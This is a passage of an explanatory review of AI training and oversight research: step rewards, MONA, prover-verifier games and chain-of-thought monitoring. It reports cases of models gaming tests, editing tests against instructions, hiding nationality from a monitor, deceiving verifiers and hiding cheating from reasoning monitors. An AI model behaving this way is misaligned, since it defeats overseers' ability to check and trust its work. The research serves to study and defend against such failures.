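DeepSeek had also tried step reward models early in the project and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the trained model learns to score well without reasoning well, and the judge then needs retraining.

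The last reason also applies to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks too. Its experience is therefore evidence against learned judges at least as much as against rewarding steps. Outcome rewards had a practical advantage because software can check a final answer in mathematics much more easily than an informal argument.

The chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1-Zero were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When training its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the result easier to read. This is a much weaker requirement than process supervision because reasoning can be in one language and still be wrong.

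Answer-based rewards then became the usual approach. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) states that most reinforcement learning methods for reasoning relied on them. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its o1 and o3 models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a belief that it used step rewards for them, inferred from OpenAI's published research.

### Step rewards for long tasks

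Agents have revived interest in step rewards. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and fails, a single zero at the end gives no indication of which call was the mistake. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) deals with this by adding the final result to a grade for each step, so that the reward for a step is

o + (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m

Here o is the outcome reward and r₁ to rₘ are independent grades from a model that is given the action and what happened next. *OpenClaw-RL* builds on RLAnything, a system by Wang and colleagues. In that system, agents that operated screens, played text games or wrote code consistently did better with both step and outcome rewards than with outcome rewards alone.

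That is evidence of another negative tax, this time for agents and with full training. But the best reward design can depend on the model's size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes experiments in which smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler rewards given at every step.

Step rewards also don't necessarily make an agent's work more legible. Because human labels cost so much, many developers now generate them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the common method, which starts from a partial solution, has the model finish it many times, and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The score of step k is then an estimate of

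P(correct final answer | problem, steps 1 to k)

This method would probably give the false first step in the algebra example a high score, since finishing from there almost always leads to 1 and −2. The labels measure whether a step helps reach the answer, so a step can score well even if it contains the kind of reasoning that process supervision was meant to catch. Agents are especially prone to this problem because, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Scoring steps this way would reward the bank's agent for skipping the sanctions search whenever its verdict was still right.

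*AttnSR* (2026) goes further in this direction. It starts at the end of a run and traces back through the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text influences later parts, then divides credit among the steps accordingly. The final result helps determine whether a step's reward is positive or negative. This may speed up learning, but it doesn't require anyone to understand or approve the steps.

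Learned judges still have the weakness that DeepSeek reported. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a judge's scores can exploit the judge's systematic errors, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the likely result is a model that sounds correct while becoming less reliable. Rewarding a chain of thought for looking harmless carries a similar risk. Judges may also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing step reward models usually failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

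The more promising designs for auditing check steps against something outside the judge. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) separates the process reward from the outcome reward, and bases the process reward on whether the agent's intermediate products meet explicit conditions and are supported by the recorded evidence. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, trains a judge to assess both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the judge with ordinary code that tests whether a step's output meets its declared specification.

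The bank could write a program that checks the harness's log and rewards the agent for running the sanctions search with the right company name, without human labels or a learned judge. But the program can't check whether the agent judged a doubtful match sensibly, so for that step the bank would still need people, or a model that the agent might learn to fool.

### Approval in place of later rewards

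Even good grades for each step may not prevent reward hacking if the agent also learns from later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes those rewards back to earlier steps, so a step that looks innocent can earn credit for making cheating possible. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed to stop passing later rewards back.

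At step i of a task with T steps, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

whereas MONA trains it to maximise only

rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is the approval given by an overseer, who predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a model or a research team, but must not base the approval on what happened afterwards. In practice, the developer splits each run into one-step episodes before updating the model.

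The agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer can see the point of each step. It gains nothing in training from setting up a later trick that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful, so the overseer doesn't need to detect the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments that they designed to encourage cheating. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards for the second step could influence the first.

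In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A separate model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the training reward but higher on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal coding agents.

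The second environment resembles the bank's work. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised references to nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

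The agent trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality barely affected its performance. An auditor reading the summaries one at a time would probably have missed the difference between the two agents.

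The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the agent still hid it. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and score twice. A fully short-sighted agent with good approval pushed in one box, as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues let the agent plan further ahead, it became better at completing the task when the approval was noisy, but also more likely to block the camera.

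Results from a fourth environment, a series of auctions, were inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude, but the bidders never settled on colluding, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA gives up

On the loan task, a bank that looked only at agreement with the labels would see MONA as losing up to 30 percentage points of accuracy, since perfect use of nationality would raise accuracy from 70% to 100%, but the designers didn't want that extra accuracy. In all three environments, the reward lost under MONA came from cheating, so the experiments don't measure how much performance drops when an agent loses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

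Farquhar and colleagues expect that cost. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. However, they prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next position, and training works perfectly, the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can therefore improve on human performance, but how much it improves depends on the overseer's foresight.

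Letting the overseer see simulated results might improve that foresight, but it can also bring the hacking back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from each summary, the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The same problem rules out automatic step labels based on how often a step leads to success. MONA therefore needs judgement based on foresight, which developers have mostly abandoned because it is expensive.

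MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write code that hard-codes the expected output for each test. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough in most cases. They intend it mainly for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

Later work has added little evidence on the cost. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the box-pushing result from DeepMind's released data, without repeating the full neural-network training. In those data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with ideal approval led to no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

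Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best learned overseer produced no hacking, but the agent did what its designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilots of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the failures to insufficient training. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence, because an agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has had little chance to discover that it could score with two.

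## Solutions written for a weaker checker

Process supervision and MONA both need an overseer who can follow the model's steps. A model much more capable than its overseer may also have to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Researchers at Anthropic in 2023 and at OpenAI in 2024 measured how much this reduces accuracy. The models they tested are now old, but more recent designs try to avoid the same losses.

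### Splitting a question into parts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of having a model reason before it answers. One of its questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

With an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning and then its answer in one pass. Chain-of-thought decomposition also takes one pass, but the model has to write sub-questions and answer each one, such as when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004). In factored decomposition, the harness gives the model each sub-question in a fresh context, without the original question. The model can use the answers to write more sub-questions, and it then answers the original question from the collected results.

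The fresh context matters because unstated reasons may influence a model's answer. If the user has hinted that Paramore came first, the model may adjust its dates to fit the hint. It can't do this when its context contains only the question "When was the band Paramore formed?"

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested faithfulness in three ways. They cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model to answer from the steps up to that point. If it gave the same answer after the first few steps, it probably didn't need the rest. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. Finally, they biased the prompt, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the correct choice in every worked example. The model's reasoning almost never mentioned these biases, so a fall in accuracy meant that something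 the reasoning left out had influenced the answer.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means more reliance on the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
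| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on nearly every test, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning. Decomposition in one context was almost as accurate as an ordinary chain of thought, but it made the model more likely to be swayed by the user's suggestion.

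Some of the lost accuracy probably came from badly written sub-questions. The model sometimes asked one that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a single model, related to Claude 1.3, and did not train it to decompose questions. They thought such training might reduce the loss.

The faithfulness scores also need careful reading, because an answer that survives an inserted mistake isn't always a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The model may correct the mistake openly in a later step. Problem difficulty matters too, as Emmons and colleagues assumed when they graded only hard problems. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models from each step of their reasoning 50 times to see whether the step changed the likely answer. On hard competition problems, nearly every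 solution contained at least one step that did, but on easier problems many contained none.

Isolating small steps can also raise accuracy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into minimal steps, has models work on each one separately, and chooses each result by vote. This approach works best when the task is mostly execution. Deciding how to divide a task takes insight, and that part sometimes went wrong in 2023.

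### A game between provers and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a much smaller model could check, but they didn't prescribe a format. The previous year's step reward models had only ranked finished solutions, whereas this training changed how the model wrote them.

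The small model is the verifier, which reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The large model plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that it accepts. Without the sneaky prover, the verifier might learn to rely on superficial features of correct solutions, such as a confident tone.

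In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. Then they trained the prover in both roles against that verifier. Both models started the next round from their original state, but the verifier's training data included the latest deceptions, so the sneaky prover had to find new ones.

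The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution fits the prover's role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or if it is wrong and the prover is sneaky.

| Verifier's score | Reward if the solution fits the role | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | V′ | −V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

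OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) illustrates the deceptions with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but wrote that five times nine is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and answered 75. A reader can catch the first error from the solution alone but has to check the question to catch the second.

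Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

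### Human checks and the legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model by rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose sharply, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. They judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from the model before training, which were clear but more often wrong. Training a model to satisfy a small verifier therefore also made its solutions easier for people to check, although no person graded them during training.

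Training the helpful prover raised accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called the gap a legibility tax, citing Leike's essay on alignment taxes.

The training also produced a model that is good at deceiving people. Contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on. This result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected it.

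### Why one text does both jobs badly

Kirchner and colleagues attributed the legibility tax mainly to requiring one text to both solve the problem and explain the solution. False starts, shorthand and repeated attempts may help a model solve a problem, but they get in the way of a reader with 45 seconds. The researchers therefore thought their measurement might overstate the tax, and they suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear justification.

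Other features of the experiment probably widened the gap. The model trained only for correctness wrote longer solutions, so it used more computation per problem. The helpful and sneaky provers shared the same weights, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly as a result. The reward also gave −1 to any correct solution that the verifier found less convincing than average. The 20-point gap is therefore the accuracy lost with one training method, on easy problems with known answers.

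Reasoning models now write a long draft before a separate final answer, which is similar to what Kirchner and colleagues suggested. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often filled their drafts with nonsensical phrases and random words, then gave perfectly coherent answers. The problem may be smaller than it first looked, because when *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting company, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30.

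A capable model's draft can be hard for a weaker one to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer portions of drafts by 12 open reasoning models and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. The most accurate reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness to the small models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth in accuracy, ranked first and third. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness to a weaker model was only mildly negative (−0.39), so an accurate model's reasoning doesn't have to be hard to follow.

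### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built the two-model design that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites that working for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, while in its sneaky role it argues for a wrong one.

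All three models were small and old. The solver and translator started from Llama 2 7B, and the verifier from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in an ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, largely because its reward required it to repeat the solver's answer. This shows that a translator can learn to repeat an answer while making its text more convincing to a verifier. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They also didn't report how much the second model adds to the cost of each answer.

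The 35-point gap to the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit of using two models. The single model had to write its solution without reasoning privately first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. Letting it write a draft that the verifier never sees would show how much the separate translator contributes. Even then, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model's final answer can change how it writes its draft, a problem that a frozen solver avoids.

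### Whether the translation is faithful

Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which was true of 99.8% of translations. They prompt the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. The translator could discard the solver's reasoning and invent a better-looking argument for the same answer.

One of their samples shows that a translation can match the solver's answer and still omit a necessary step. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 42 × 3 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's version calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but gave the answer as 126, so a reader has to do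 the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

Stronger models show a similar gap. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were about equally accurate on final answers but differed significantly in how often they could prove them.

In mathematics, an unfaithful translation may not matter, because a valid proof shows that the theorem is true no matter how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which requires an account of how the model reached it. The bank's decisions are different because a regulator may ask why it refused a company. If the solver refused the company because of the owner's nationality, a translator could write a plausible justification based on cash flow, and its statements might all be true even though it omits the real reason.

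Rewriting a proof so that a computer can check it can change the argument. Lean is a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows, however persuasively it is written. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes a system that rewrites ordinary proofs for Lean. For some number theory problems, the system's prompt includes advice to ignore the original proof and check every case, because Lean handles that more easily. The resulting proof is valid but differs from the original. The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out.

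Translating a proof for such a strict checker can also take many attempts. In *LEAP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro received correct informal proofs and had 128 attempts to translate each one into Lean. It succeeded on 6 of 30 basic olympiad-style problems and 1 of 30 advanced ones. These mid-2026 results are for a model working alone, and *LEAP* proposes an agent that divides a proof into smaller lemmas.

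*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) goes furthest in separating explanation from solution. Its teacher model receives both the question and the correct solution, and earns a reward if its explanation helps a student model reach that solution. A second reward term penalises steps to which the student assigns low probability. The explanation may be excellent for learning, but it doesn't record how anyone solved the problem.

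Rewarding agreement with a checker doesn't make a text faithful either. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a model to explain code and include claims that a program could verify. The claims agreed with the program 98.6% of the time, but the surrounding prose described unrelated algorithms.

Even a translator that tries to preserve the reasoning must leave some steps out, and the text may not show which ones mattered. In a geometry problem described by Du and colleagues, a model stopped twice to look for an error, using similar words each time. One check changed nothing, while the other raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions could identify the important steps better than chance, but far from reliably. A translator that removes apparent repetition could easily remove the check that made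 the answer more likely.

Researchers could test translations by changing a step in the solver's working and checking whether the translation changes too, much as Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested chains of thought. Another test, proposed in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. That paper reports encouraging results for models' explanations of their own answers. Kim and Lee ran neither kind of test on their translator.

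A simpler precaution is to keep the solver's original text alongside the translation, so that an auditor can compare them. Customers of closed models often can't do this because the companies provide only summaries of the models' reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study for this reason.

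## Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

A solver's original text helps an auditor only if training hasn't taught the solver what to leave out. Developers of reasoning models read the chain of thought to find misbehaviour, and once they find it, they have an obvious reason to penalise it in training. The penalty can improve the model's behaviour, but it can also produce a model that misbehaves without writing anything suspicious.

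Reading an agent's chain of thought helps predict what it will do next because of how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning leads to high-reward answers, and a model that first learned from human writing tends to reason in ordinary language. If a coding agent writes that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests, it becomes more likely to skip them.

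A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought isn't fully faithful, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour. It cares about faithfulness only where a lack of it makes prediction worse.

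*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (OpenAI, March 2025), lists several reasons why developers might reward or penalise the chain of thought anyway. Penalising plans to cheat might produce a better-behaved agent, and shorter reasoning costs less to run. A company that shows customers the raw reasoning also has to make it comply with usage policies, since a model may write out dangerous information before deciding to refuse a request. Showing a summary written by another model avoids the need for such training. Companies therefore use summaries, which make outside auditing harder, partly so that they can leave the reasoning itself untrained.

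### Catching cheats by reading

Baker and colleagues monitored OpenAI's most capable model of the time during its training. The model had to add features to software so that a set of tests passed. It found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or make tests skip themselves. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could count the cases afterwards and compare two monitors, each of which was GPT-4o, a weaker model, with a simple prompt.

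| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks combined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of alarms that matched one of the two hacks. It understates both monitors' performance because they were meant to detect any cheating and also flagged rarer, task-specific tricks, such as writing an empty function where the tests were weak. The 95% covers only two simple hacks that people could also spot, and the team had detected one of them as early as the monitor did. Nobody knows how many hacks both the monitor and the team missed.

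The alarms were useful even though OpenAI didn't use them as a penalty. The team fixed the bugs that made each detected hack possible, and the hacking rate dropped quickly. Baker and colleagues point out that even fixing bugs this way selects slightly for hacks that the monitor can't detect, because nobody fixes those, but they had found no evidence of such an effect.

### Adding the monitor to the reward

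In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced reasoning model to repair small codebases. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. This gave them a measure of cheating that didn't depend on the monitor, which developers rarely have.

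One agent was rewarded whenever it passed the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, but its intention was plain in its chain of thought, and halfway through training a GPT-4o monitor that saw only the reasoning caught almost every case. Another agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, this agent produced more genuine solutions than the first, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it. The agent would discuss possible fixes and files to examine in its reasoning, then alter a test so that it passed.

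The penalised agent behaves better than the unpenalised one, which cheats more. But a developer without an independent measure of cheating would see the penalised agent pass its tests without ever triggering the monitor, and would have no reason to look further. With the unpenalised agent, the developer can see what is wrong and repair the tasks.

Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept a *monitorability tax*, which is the improvement they give up by not putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. Early in training, the penalised agent solved more problems than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often, so a developer who stopped there would have had a more capable and equally safe model. But the developer would have needed the independent measure to know when to stop. Without it, as in ordinary training, part of the improvement was never safely available.

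The monitor can also help after training, by rejecting suspicious attempts and making the agent try again. Baker and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts per problem. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating rose rapidly in the penalised agent's accepted solutions but stayed at the same low rate in the unpenalised agent's. However, the unpenalised agent needed many attempts, and by the middle of training it often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32.

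These results complicate the case for process supervision, since penalising bad reasoning is a form of process supervision. Unlike someone grading algebra, a monitor that looks for bad intentions can judge only from the model's own text, and the model can change that text without changing what it does. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer might grade one part of the chain of thought and leave the rest ungraded, but they did not test this.

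The experiment probably makes concealment look easier than it would be in practice. The monitor saw none of the agent's actions. If it had, it would have had a good chance of noticing an altered test. More elaborate cheating may also be hard to do without reasoning about it in writing. But models keep getting better at working without a written chain of thought, so this protection could weaken.

### Pressure in the companies' own training

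Google has since reported a similar effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the chain of thought never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

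If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that the problem was getting slightly better.

Developers have also graded reasoning by accident. OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought, but when it scanned its past training for such pressure, it found that some graders had access to the reasoning of the models they scored. The safety research organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's account in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for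 Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability, though it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

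Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had raised. It still worried about rare statements. If a model mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 attempts in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently in error), too few to change the graders' average scores. But frontier training is so large that even a tiny fraction of it could exceed the amount of training in almost any published experiment on the subject. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while remaining just as easy to monitor in every other way. Redwood Research put the chance that the mistake had suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%.

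In that scenario, a monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, because the model would still reason about the action. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model has a bad goal.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't remove all the training pressure on it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding the final output can still affect the reasoning. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may generalise and write harmless-looking reasoning. Also, each token depends on those before it, so if harmless-looking reasoning makes an acceptable answer more likely, training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. The paper tests a remedy for each problem, and together they improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

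Even a standard training setting can make a model's chain of thought misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, the models learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem, although nobody had graded what they wrote.

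Companies also train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on reasoning that earlier training has already distorted. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes, to keep pressure off the chain of thought, but the speaker concedes that an earlier stage of training on examples did put some pressure on it. Redwood Research thinks such indirect effects could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing only on the grading.

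### A score for monitorability

Claims that training left monitorability unchanged depend on the measure. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which accompanied the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them. In each, a monitor looks at what an agent wrote or did and predicts some property of its behaviour. The score, called g-mean², is

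g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases having the property that are flagged by the monitor, and the true negative rate is the share of cases lacking it that are cleared. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

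The environments test prediction in different ways. In some, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect that the change affected the answer. Some use problems that can be solved in only a few valid ways, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In others, the monitor has to predict an outcome that researchers can check independently, such as whether code cheats its tests.

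A test that adds a hint must account for how often the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model gives that answer in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and in 18 of 30 with it. The hint explains only about 12 of the 18, and even a perfect monitor has no reason to flag the rest. With so few attempts, an apparent effect may also be chance. Guan and colleagues found that this had misled OpenAI in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a large training run, but by then the model was hardly sandbagging, and the monitor received low scores for failing to detect random variation. OpenAI now uses 18 of each set of 30 attempts to decide whether there is an effect and the other 12 to compute the score.

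On these tests, OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, and in almost every setting a monitor did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. Monitorability was very low, however, on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a model is trying to please the user. A bank worried that its agents favour the clerk's first impression of an applicant might therefore learn little from the agents' reasoning.

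The score also penalizes a model for leaving out a factor on an easy problem it could have solved without writing anything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes a version that counts only cases where the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. As the title indicates, monitors still failed in some of those cases. This weakens the argument that serious misbehaviour will always show up in the text because it is too difficult to plan without writing.

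### A smaller model that thinks for longer

In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI also used "monitorability tax" in a different sense, which concerns the choice of model rather than rewards. A large model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning internally and write less down. A smaller model may reach the same answers by writing a longer chain of thought, which gives the monitor more to read.

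To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at points where they had the same average pass rate across GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and CodeForces. Without this matching, a more capable model could look easier or harder to monitor simply because it solved different problems.

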